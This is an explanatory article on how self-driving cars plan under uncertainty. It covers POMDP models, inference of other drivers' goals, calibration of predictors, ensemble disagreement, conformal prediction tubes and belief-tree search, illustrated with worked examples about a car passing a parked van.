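# Safe decisions by self-driving cars when outcomes and objectives are uncertain

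## How a self-driving car decides, and two things it does not know

In a self-driving car, software finds a route, tracks the surrounding traffic, chooses when to yield or overtake, and works the steering, throttle and brakes. It makes these choices many times a second. It cannot be certain what will follow from an action, because other people may act unpredictably and because sensors, tyres and road surfaces vary. It also has an incomplete account of what people want from its driving. For example, nobody has written down, for every street, how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth, or when a driver may cross a solid line to get round an obstruction.

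The second gap is easy to overlook because a passenger seems to state the goal plainly. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a drive from York to London. The destination gives almost no guidance on details such as how closely to pass a cyclist. A human driver fills in the necessary details on the way, and automation hands those decisions to a machine.

### From sensors to steering

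Engineers usually describe the software as a chain that starts with sensing. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, describes its own system in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds through rain and fog. A stored high-definition map is another input. Perception software uses these inputs to identify objects and their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. The planner then selects a trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point, and the controller converts it into steering angles and accelerations.

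Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, reduce the chain to two stages: the car infers the present and future state of the road as probabilities, then chooses an action by weighing the risks. A mistake in the first stage carries over into the second. Bin Firoz (2025), in *Autonomous Driving is Hard*, mentions perception software that mistakes a person on the road for a person on the pavement. A planner that receives this error can work correctly and still drive the car at that person.

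In current systems, these stages are less separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose components pass learned numerical signals to each other, so engineers can train them all together. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features that other software can check. A fast component combines the sensor data, while a slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, adds information about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A single decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but the decoder also generates signals for validating trajectories, so an outsider cannot easily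 judge how independent the layer is.

Driving decisions also differ in the length of time they cover. Bin Firoz divides them into three kinds. Strategic decisions, such as choosing a route, cover minutes to hours. Tactical decisions, such as merging or overtaking, cover seconds to minutes. Operational decisions, such as pressing the brake, cover milliseconds to seconds. Jamgochian's Stanford dissertation, *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems* (2024), describes the same layers in software, with a route planner at the top, a middle layer that picks waypoints and manoeuvres based on the other traffic, and controllers at the bottom. The split keeps the computation manageable, since no computer could plan an hour's journey one steering angle at a time. It also gives engineers several places to insert a safety check. Most of the hard choices about uncertainty, such as whether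 to yield, pass or change lane, are made in the middle layer.

A self-driving car computes a plan but usually executes only its first action before sensing again and replanning. This cycle is called receding-horizon control.

### The decision in symbols

The standard model of repeated choice with uncertain results is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states S, where a state s describes the road at one instant, including the positions and speeds of everyone on it
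- a set of actions A, such as "yield" or "change lane"
- a transition model T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), a formula that scores what happens and that the car tries to maximise (many planners minimise a cost function instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

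"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action. The best policy maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Planners rarely evaluate this long sum directly. They use a recursion that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

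The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from s′ onward. The best action in state s is the one with the largest Q. Beliefs about the world, represented by T, and preferences, represented by R, affect the choice only through how the values of Q compare.

An MDP assumes that the car observes the state exactly. The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations O and an observation model Z(a, s′, o) = P(o | a, s′), the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. The car now holds a belief b, a probability for each state it might be in, and revises the belief after every step:

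new b(s′) ∝ Z(a, s′, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum over all earlier states s projects the old belief forward. The factor Z then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers the probability of the others. A POMDP's policy maps beliefs, rather than states, to actions.

Designers choose what goes into such a model. For example, *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a recent driving planner, includes in the state the position, speed, heading and shape of every road user, and treats the others' intentions as the uncertain part. The car has nine actions, which combine three reference paths with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Each action lasts 2 seconds and the planner looks 8 seconds ahead, so there are 9⁴, or 6,561, possible sequences for each imagined future. The reward trades off safety, efficiency and comfort. A standard car-following formula sets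 the car's speed, so the nine actions do not include slowing down for a person nobody has seen yet.

Planners that run in a moving car compute approximate solutions because POMDPs of realistic size are too hard to solve exactly. Jamgochian notes that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete with a finite horizon and undecidable with an infinite one. PSPACE-completeness means in practice that the worst cases become unmanageable as the problem grows, and undecidability means that no algorithm solves every case.

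### Three kinds of uncertainty

Jamgochian sorts the difficulties by the part of the model they affect. Outcome uncertainty means that the same action in the same situation can lead to different results, so even a perfect T gives only probabilities for the next state, s′. State uncertainty means that the car does not know the present state, s, exactly, because of sensor noise, blocked views or other people's hidden intentions. The POMDP therefore uses a belief in place of s. Objective uncertainty means that nobody fully knows which goals, rules and trade-offs should guide the car, so R is not fully known.

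Uncertainty about objectives differs from the other two kinds because a planner without the reward function R has nothing to maximise. With T, Z and R, it can compute a sensible action under any amount of outcome and state uncertainty, given enough computing time. When the objective is uncertain, Jamgochian uses what he calls a reward-free MDP, a model without a reward function, and relies on records of human driving instead. For outcome and state uncertainty, he keeps the reward and adds constraints on accumulated harm.

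An older distinction also applies across these three. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains even with a perfect model, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could remove. Cooke and colleagues class the variability of human behaviour as aleatoric. Better records improve the estimate of how often pedestrians step into the road, but they do not determine what the next pedestrian will do. A prediction model trained in Britain and used in the Netherlands, where traffic keeps to the other side, has epistemic uncertainty that Dutch data would reduce.

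The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), a paper on language models, gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone builds a model that includes the coin's exact physical state. The label therefore depends more on the model than on the coin. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that machine-learning researchers have used each of the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities.

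Blocked views fit the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty especially badly. Someone either is or isn't standing behind a parked van, so the uncertainty isn't due to chance, yet a million more recordings of other vans would not resolve it, while one look from the far pavement would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, cannot be reduced by any amount of data from the usual source, and can be removed by a single observation of a different kind. Whether more data will help a car therefore depends on the kind of data, and sometimes the useful observation comes from moving the car or adding a sensor rather than from retraining the model.

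### A car passes a parked van

For example, a car drives along a 60-metre stretch of street past a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. It can cross the stretch at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) or at 9 m/s (about 32 km/h). A pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead with probability p = 0.01. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

The choice here is between speeds because expert drivers typically change their speed rather than their path near parked vehicles, according to *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Developers also train driving models on this kind of scene. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses simulated pedestrians, one in five of them a child, who emerge from a blocked view. A rule-based expert demonstrates the correct driving by slowing down before the blind spot.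 It approaches in exactly the same way in a paired scene where nobody emerges, because the two scenes look alike when it has to choose.

At speed v the car covers 0.5v metres before the brakes act, and needs a further v²/(2 × 6) metres to stop.

| Speed | Time for 60 m | Reaction distance | Total stopping distance | If the pedestrian steps out at 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 5.00 s | 6.0 m | 18.00 m | impact at about 8.5 m/s |
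| 9 m/s | 6.67 s | 4.5 m | 11.25 m | stops 0.75 m short |

With 6 metres left for braking, the car's impact speed is √(12² − 2 × 6 × 6) = √72, or about 8.5 m/s (roughly 31 km/h). If the car were travelling a quarter slower, it would narrowly avoid this serious collision.

The price of the lower speed is 1.67 seconds. To compare that with a collision, the car needs both on one scale, so let C be the harm of the collision in seconds of delay. Crossing at 12 m/s then has an expected cost of 5 + pC, and crossing at 9 m/s costs 6.67. Slowing down pays only if

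p × C > 1.67

With p = 0.01, the break-even value of C is about 167 seconds. Almost everyone would consider injuring a pedestrian worse than a three-minute delay, so the car should slow down. The exact value of C matters more where pedestrians are rare. If C is 1,000 seconds, the car should slow down whenever p is above about 1 in 600. If C is a million seconds, that threshold falls to about 1.7 in a million, and the car would crawl past nearly every parked vehicle in a city.

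This example is simplified. The car changes speed instantly and has only two speeds to choose from, the pedestrian appears at one fixed distance, and the time the car loses after stopping is ignored. The example also uses a single number, p, where a POMDP would separate the belief that someone is behind the van from the chance that such a person steps out. These might be 0.05 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.01. If the car's cameras can see under the van and find no feet, but would miss a hidden person's feet 40% of the time, the belief falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. Then p falls to about 0.004, and the break-even value of C rises to about 400 seconds. In this example, p is part of outcome uncertainty and C is part of objective uncertainty.

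The example also shows that p alone is not enough to measure the car's uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to measure uncertainty by the loss a decision-maker expects when it takes the best action given its beliefs. Here, an undisturbed crossing at 12 m/s has zero loss. With p = 0.01 and C = 100, the best action is to keep going, at an expected loss of 1 second. With the same p and C = 1,000, the best action is to slow down, at a loss of 1.67 seconds. If the car knew in advance whether the pedestrian would step out, its expected loss in the second case would fall to under 0.02 seconds, because it would slow down only when it had to, one time in a hundred. The value of a better sensor therefore also depends on C.

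### Two errors, one speed

Suppose the correct values are p = 0.01 and C = 1,000. The product is 10, well above 1.67, so the car should slow down. One faulty car has the right C, but its poor predictor puts p at 0.001. Another has the right p, but its designers set C at 100. Both cars calculate a product of 1 and drive past the van at 12 m/s, so an observer on the pavement can't tell that their errors are different.

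Counts of pedestrians near parked vans would correct the first car's estimate of the danger. The second car's estimate is already accurate, so its designers instead need to find out how much people value avoiding a collision. To tell the cars apart, an engineer has to hold one of the two quantities fixed. If the engineer gives both cars p = 0.005, the first computes a product of 5 and slows, while the second computes 0.5 and does not.

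The same difficulty arises wherever people try to infer goals from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys research in economics and machine learning on inferring preferences from observed choices. Both fields face what the survey calls the identification problem, in which several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Uncertainty about what the person believes makes the problem worse. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers that it go left. A learning system that knows the true layout, and assumes the person knows it too, wrongly concludes that the person must value something on the left.

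Researchers usually get around this problem by assuming they know either people's rewards or their beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes earlier work that assumes people's beliefs about how the world responds are correct and infers their rewards. The paper instead uses tasks with known rewards to infer people's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy offer a way to recover both, but it requires further assumptions about how people choose. A car company cannot rely on any of these assumptions without checking it, because drivers misjudge hidden pedestrians too.

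A car can also behave correctly when its values for p and C are both wrong. Suppose a third car has p ten times too high, at 0.1, and C ten times too low, at 100. The product is still 10, so the car slows for the van as it should and passes any test on that street. If its engineers then improve the predictor and the estimate of p drops to the true value of 0.01, the product falls to 1 and the car starts to drive past the van at 12 m/s.

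## Predicting other road users, including what they want

The van example assumed that p, the probability that a pedestrian steps out, was known. A real car has to estimate such probabilities for everyone in view from a few seconds of observed movement, and keep revising them. Some predictors first infer where a person is trying to go and derive the likely movements from that. Others learn from recorded traffic how people tend to move next, given how they have just moved. Both give the planner a probability distribution over future movements.

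### Inferring another driver's goal

Suppose the car must move into the opposite lane to get round the parked van, and an oncoming driver will reach the gap at about the same time. The driver may want to go first or to let the car through. The car cannot observe which, but it can observe whether the driver brakes.

Roboticists often assume that people usually, though not always, choose actions that serve their goals. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write this assumption as

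P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value to the other person of taking action a in situation s when their goal is g, and the sum runs over every action a′ they could take. This is the noisy-rationality model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. All actions are equally likely when β is 0, and the probability of the best action approaches 1 as β grows.

The car holds a belief b(g) over the possible goals and revises it with Bayes' rule after each observed action:

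new b(g) ∝ P(a | s, g) × b(g)

To work through one update, give the oncoming driver two actions, braking and holding speed, and let the action that fits the goal be worth 2 units more than the other. With β = 1, a driver who wants to yield brakes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A driver who wants to go first brakes with probability 0.12. If 30% of drivers yield at places like this, then after the car sees the other vehicle brake, its belief that the driver is yielding becomes

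(0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 0.76

The car can now predict the next action by averaging over the two goals. The probability that the driver brakes again is 0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.12, or about 0.70. Before the observation, the same calculation gave 0.35.

The goal no longer appears in that result. What remains is the probability of an event, and the planner can put it into the transition model T just as it would the probability of a skid. Another person's unknown objective is therefore outcome uncertainty for the car, which can plan around it without ever finding out what the driver wanted. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, use the same kind of sum to predict where people on foot will be. (Inferring the car's own objective from people is a separate problem.)

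The value of β determines how much the car learns from each movement. With β = 0.5, the same braking raises the belief in yielding to only 0.54, and with β = 0 the belief stays at 0.3.

### When a person's behaviour does not fit the model

A person may have a goal that is missing from the car's list, or be avoiding something the car cannot see. Fisac and colleagues therefore use β to measure how well the model currently explains the person's behaviour, not how rational the person is. In their example, someone walking towards a known destination swerves around spilled coffee that the robot has not detected. A robot with a fixed, high β keeps predicting that the person will walk straight, and can come dangerously close to them.

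Fisac and colleagues instead hold a belief over about ten values of β and update it as they would a belief over goals. When the person does something unlikely under the model, probability shifts towards low values of β. The predicted positions then spread out, and the robot leaves more room. Between observations, the belief drifts back towards equal weights, so old evidence gradually counts for less. They demonstrated this with a small quadcopter flying near a walking person, using a planner that accepted a collision probability of up to 1%.

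Lu and colleagues update beliefs about goals and β together. They simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which makes the calculation about 300 times faster than the equivalent on an ordinary processor and allows 125 predictions a second. They tested the method on a real robot moving among several people. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) adapts the idea to vehicles, using a belief about how far to trust a model of their acceleration.

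Most of a vehicle's possible goals can be identified from the road layout. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) generates possible destinations from the layout, plans a good route to each, and uses these plans to infer which destination best explains the vehicle's behaviour. *GRIT* (2021) instead uses decision trees, trained on recorded traffic, to estimate how likely the observed movement is given each goal. The predictor in *Flash* (2022) removes a goal that has become impossible, such as an exit ramp the vehicle has already passed, and redistributes its probability among the remaining goals.

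The car can also infer things it cannot see from how other drivers behave. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) notes that a driver may look irrational until the model includes something hidden from the car. Its algorithm infers the driver's goal and the hidden factor together.

This matters at the parked van, because the oncoming driver may be able to see behind it. Suppose this driver would brake with probability 0.8 if someone were standing there and 0.1 if not. If the oncoming vehicle brakes, the car's estimated probability of a hidden pedestrian rises from 0.05 to about 0.30. If such a person steps out one time in five, as before, p rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, and the break-even value of C falls from 167 seconds to about 28. A predictor limited to the explanations "yield" and "go first" would treat the same braking as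 evidence that the driver is giving way, which would favor driving on.

The noisy-rationality formula's probabilities also depend heavily on which options the designer lists, a weakness described in *LESS is More* (2020). For example, if braking and holding speed are equally valuable, each gets a probability of one-half. If the designer splits braking into two almost identical options, "brake at 2 m/s²" and "brake at 2.1 m/s²", the total probability of braking rises to two-thirds, although nothing about the driver has changed. The paper proposes a model that accounts for how similar each option is to the others.

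### Several futures, each with a weight

Many current predictors skip the explicit list of values and train a neural network on recorded traffic. The network outputs several possible trajectories for each road user, with a probability for each, because the same past can lead to different futures. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CogDrive*, express the prediction as a weighted mixture:

P(Y) = Σ wₖ N(μₖ, Σₖ)

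Y is the future position, μₖ is the centre of the k-th possible path at that moment, and N is a bell curve with spread Σₖ. The weights wₖ add up to 1.

CogDrive also labels the interaction between two vehicles as yielding, neutral or aggressive, according to how the direction from one to the other turns over time. With three possible labels per neighbour, five neighbours would give 243 combinations, so the system considers only the nearest neighbours. Huang and colleagues add the labels to training because close interactions are rare in the recordings and networks tend to mispredict them when accuracy matters most.

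A planner cannot safely replace the mixture with its average. Suppose the oncoming driver is travelling at 10 m/s and the narrow gap beside the van is 25 to 35 metres ahead of that driver. A yielding driver brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after 10 metres. A driver who goes first travels 30 metres in 3 seconds and is then in the gap. With weights of 0.76 and 0.24, the average position after 3 seconds is 14.8 metres, where neither driver would be. A planner that used this average would treat the gap as empty and send the car in, with a 24% chance of meeting the other vehicle there.

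A network can produce this average without anyone intending it. If engineers train it to output the single path with the smallest expected squared error, the average is the correct output. Fitting one wide bell curve to both futures doesn't help much, because the curve is still highest at 14.8 metres.

Planning for only the most likely path has the opposite fault, because it ignores the 24% case. Huang and colleagues note that such planners are fast but often fail when other people do something rare and dangerous. The planner therefore needs each path separately, with its probability, so it can keep several responses open or choose an action that reveals the other driver's intent.

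### Are the probabilities right?

Researchers often score predictors by their displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions. When a predictor outputs several paths, a common version counts only the path that came closest. That score is a poor test of the weights the predictor gives its paths. A predictor that gave the correct path a weight of 0.05 would score as well as one that gave it 0.76.

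A predictor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives yielding a probability of 0.76 on 1,000 occasions, about 760 of those drivers should yield. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) lists the usual measures. A calibration curve groups predictions by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

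A predictor can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of oncoming drivers yield, a predictor that always outputs 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish drivers who will yield from those who won't. Average calibration scores can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. In the van example, the poor predictor put p at 0.001 instead of 0.01. That error of 0.009 barely changes the average score, but it kept the car from slowing down.

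There is some evidence that calibration affects driving decisions as well as scores. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested predictors by connecting them to a planner and running the planner on scenes from real-world recordings. Large improvements in calibration led to more successful plans, while small ones made no noticeable difference. Lower displacement error did not necessarily improve planning. The better-calibrated predictors also led to moderately longer paths and travel times, because the planner kept further away from people.

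Engineers can correct a network's predicted probabilities after training, using held-out data and without changing the network, or they can penalise poor calibration during training. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes both approaches, along with methods that flag predictions that call for caution without changing the probabilities. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), calibration has received much less attention than other parts of motion prediction. Current systems often overestimate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or complex ones.

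### Disagreement between networks as a warning

A network produces an output even for a scene unlike anything in its training data. One way to detect such scenes is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points and different samples of the data. Their outputs tend to be similar where they had plenty of data and to differ more in unfamiliar scenes, so the spread of the outputs is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

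In an early driving experiment, reported in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Hoel, Wolff and Laine trained ten networks to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer on a simulated three-lane, one-way highway. Each network estimated the value, Q, of ten possible actions, which combined changes of speed and lane, without predicting other vehicles' paths. The researchers added a fixed random function to each network so that their estimates would differ unless training data made them converge.

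Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of the ten Q values by their mean. In familiar traffic this ratio settled at about 0.01, so they set a limit of 0.02 and barred any action whose ratio exceeded it. If every action exceeded the limit, the truck stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

They then tested the truck in situations missing from its training:

- **A stopped vehicle.** Traffic in training had desired speeds of at least 15 m/s. When a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, the ensemble's average still favoured keeping speed, which would have caused a crash. The disagreement rose above the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time. A single network trained in a similar way braked too late and crashed.
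- **A speeding vehicle.** A car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. Disagreement about changing lanes was above 0.025, so the truck stayed where it was and braked gently until the car had passed. The single network changed lanes and caused a collision.
- **Oncoming traffic.** Disagreement was above 0.2, ten times the limit.

The stopped-vehicle test shows why the warning is useful. The ensemble preferred the wrong action, and the spread of its values prevented the crash. The speeding-vehicle result is less reassuring, because 0.025 is so close to the threshold that a slightly higher one would have allowed the lane change. The researchers chose the test situations themselves and ran all of them in simulation. Hard braking in an unfamiliar scene can also be unsafe, for example when another vehicle is close behind.

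Training the ensemble took 72 hours, compared with 36 for the single network. In its survey of newer predictors, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation. This method runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Neither approach would flag the hidden pedestrian, because a parked van is a familiar input and ten well-trained networks could all estimate p at 0.01.

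### Conformal prediction: a region with a stated coverage

An ensemble gives a warning but no guarantee about how often the prediction will be wrong. Conformal prediction does give one, and it works with any predictor, however poor. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard procedure for a moving road user:

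1. Set aside N recorded encounters that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each encounter, measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment.
3. Sort these N errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. Draw a tube with that radius around each new predicted path, and make the car stay out of it.

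With 99 encounters and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the car adds 1.4 metres to its normal safety gap around the predicted path. The true path stays inside the tube with at least 90% probability.

The guarantee follows from ranking the errors. If the new encounter comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but its large errors make the tube wide.

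A stricter guarantee needs more data. For α = 0.01, the car's developers need at least 99 encounters, and with fewer the formula gives an infinite radius. The basic guarantee holds on average across the samples the developers could have recorded. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a more cautious version that holds with 95% confidence for the particular sample the developers have. With 1,000 encounters and α = 0.1, it takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

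The 90% is also an average over encounters, so the tube can fail much more often in one type of scene if it fails less often in others. If a visible pedestrian beside the van steps out once in a hundred times, a 90% tube could miss every one of those cases and still meet its guarantee. A pedestrian hidden behind the van has no predicted path to draw a tube around.

### When other people react to the car

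The rank argument assumes that the old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with encounters in which the car accelerates.

The tube itself can cause this failure. Once it is added, the car leaves more room, other people respond to the extra room, and the recorded errors no longer describe how they behave. Collecting new recordings changes the radius, which changes the car's driving again. Fisac and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the person does not react to the robot, but that assumption is hard to defend when two drivers are approaching the same gap.

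Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until it settles. They start with no tube, record encounters, calculate a radius and drive with it. Then they record again, moving only part of the way to each new radius to avoid sudden changes. They prove that the process converges if each change in the radius affects people's behaviour so little that the next correction is smaller. Their guarantee applies only after the radius and the behaviour have stopped changing.

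The tests used simulated vehicles that had to cross paths. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The acceptable miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
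| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the tube much too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles it made the tube too narrow, and the true position fell outside it 40% of the time. Developers therefore cannot assume that ignoring reactions errs on the side of caution. The small differences in collisions are weaker evidence, because the two-vehicle test had only 200 runs, so a rate of 1.5% is three collisions. Repeated calibration without retraining slightly exceeded its 10% target with three vehicles, and Binny and Dixit report that the tube's radius began to change again when they continued the process. They leave tests on physical robots to future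 work.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the guarantee to hold in every round, including the early ones. They start with a radius so large that it is safe whatever people do. After each round they measure the new error quantile, q, and then add a margin for the reactions that the next change of plan might cause:

next radius ≥ q + L × (largest change in the car's control inputs)

L is an upper limit on how far other people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the car's inputs. The formula is circular, because the change in the car's plan depends on the next radius. If the planner also responds smoothly to the radius, the two sensitivities combine into one number, κ. When the measured quantile is below the old radius, the solution is

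next radius = (q + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ)

The car or robot becomes less cautious gradually, at a pace limited by the possible reactions. In one of the paper's simulations, with quadcopters, the starting radius was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or about 3.8 metres, and after five rounds it was close to 1 metre.

In their other simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, and the predictor deliberately ignored this reaction. With the extra margin, the tube met its target of containing the pedestrian's path at least 90% of the time. When the researchers recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled. The quadcopter simulation was a weaker test of safety because every method, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided all collisions. The other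 quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

The guarantee depends on L, and a choice between yielding and going first may not have a useful L. If the car approaches slightly more slowly, another driver can decide to go instead of wait, which moves their path by many metres. An L large enough to cover that jump would keep the tube very wide. Each round of the car-pedestrian simulation also used 1,000 repetitions of the same encounter, which would not be available on a real street. The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one-third, so the quadcopter result, with κ at 0.6, is evidence from simulation only. The safety guarantee does not need that condition.

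Some other methods adjust the tube continuously while the car drives. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one such method, AdaptNC, has a guarantee that covers the average miss rate over a long run. A car's predictions could average a 10% miss rate over a year and still miss in most encounters at one difficult junction.

### When the street differs from the recordings

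Exchangeability also fails when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the car, as when traffic gets denser or visibility worsens. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address this by using a quantity the car can observe to indicate the current conditions. They train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for each value of that quantity. The car observes the current value, generates errors for it and calculates the tube from them. It then widens the tube to allow for differences between artificial and real errors.

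The guarantee covers every tracked vehicle over the whole drive, with a target of 90% in the tests, if the allowance is large enough and the planner can always find a permitted path. Setting the allowance is difficult because, as Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know how large it must be without prior knowledge of the new conditions. They estimate it from data recorded in those conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions they have seen.

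Their simulation had a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, and the observed quantity was the vehicles' average sideways speed. The researchers trained the generative model on five sets of conditions and tested it on those and five more. When the car planned only once, at the start, the tube from fixed recordings led to frequent safety violations, and the tube from artificial errors without the extra allowance led to some. Both versions with the allowance kept the 90% coverage and were almost perfectly safe. Replanning during the drive prevented many of the collisions even when the tube was invalid, so a low collision count is weak evidence that a tube is valid.

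Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors increased the computing time for each planning step from about 0.04 seconds to under 0.5 seconds. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but at 12 m/s a car covers 6 metres in half a second, half the distance to the pedestrian in the van example. The test also made only modest changes, with slightly faster vehicles and small sideways shifts in their destinations. The method does not cover people who react to the car, which the researchers leave to future work.

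## Planning over several futures

A predictor can describe several ways the next few seconds may go, but the car can carry out only one action now. The car will observe more before it makes most of its later choices, so its plan need not assume a single future. Some planners account for these later observations by searching through possible actions and observations in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Others optimise one trajectory that later splits into several. In both cases, the plan depends on what information the car is expected to gain and when.

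### Tree search from a belief

When the state is hidden, the Bellman recursion applies to the belief b instead of the state:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

The first sum averages the immediate reward over the states the car might be in. The second sum covers the observations that could follow action a, and b′ is the car's updated belief after each one.

Online planners estimate Q only for the car's current belief. They repeat this cycle while it drives:

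1. Draw sample states from the belief. Each sample fills in the hidden facts, for example that someone is behind the van.
2. For each sample, try a sequence of actions. After each action, draw the next state from T and an observation from Z, and add up the rewards.
3. Group the simulated runs that share the same actions and observations. The car could not tell these runs apart, so they must all get the same next action.
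4. Work backwards from the end. The value of a group is the value of its best next action, and the value of an action is the average over the observations that follow it.
5. Carry out the best first action, take a real observation, update the belief and start again.

In the van example, suppose the view behind the van opens after 30 metres. As before, a pedestrian is behind the van with probability 0.05 and would step out one time in five, and a collision has a cost of C = 1,000 seconds. The planner draws 1,000 states, about 50 of which contain a pedestrian. If it simulates driving at 12 m/s all the way, about 10 runs end in a collision, and the average cost is 5 seconds of travel plus 10 seconds for collisions, or 15 seconds.

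If the car simulates driving the first 30 metres at 9 m/s, the runs split into two groups. In the 950 runs with a clear view, the best next action is to speed up to 12 m/s, and the crossing takes 3.33 + 2.50 = 5.83 seconds. In the other 50, the car stays at 9 m/s and the crossing takes 6.67 seconds. The average crossing time is about 5.88 seconds, so the car starts slowly.

The result depends on drawing enough samples. With only 100, there is a 37% chance that none includes a pedestrian stepping out, in which case the search shows no benefit from slowing down. With 1,000, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. Designers can also draw dangerous states more often than their probability warrants and compensate by giving them less weight in the average.

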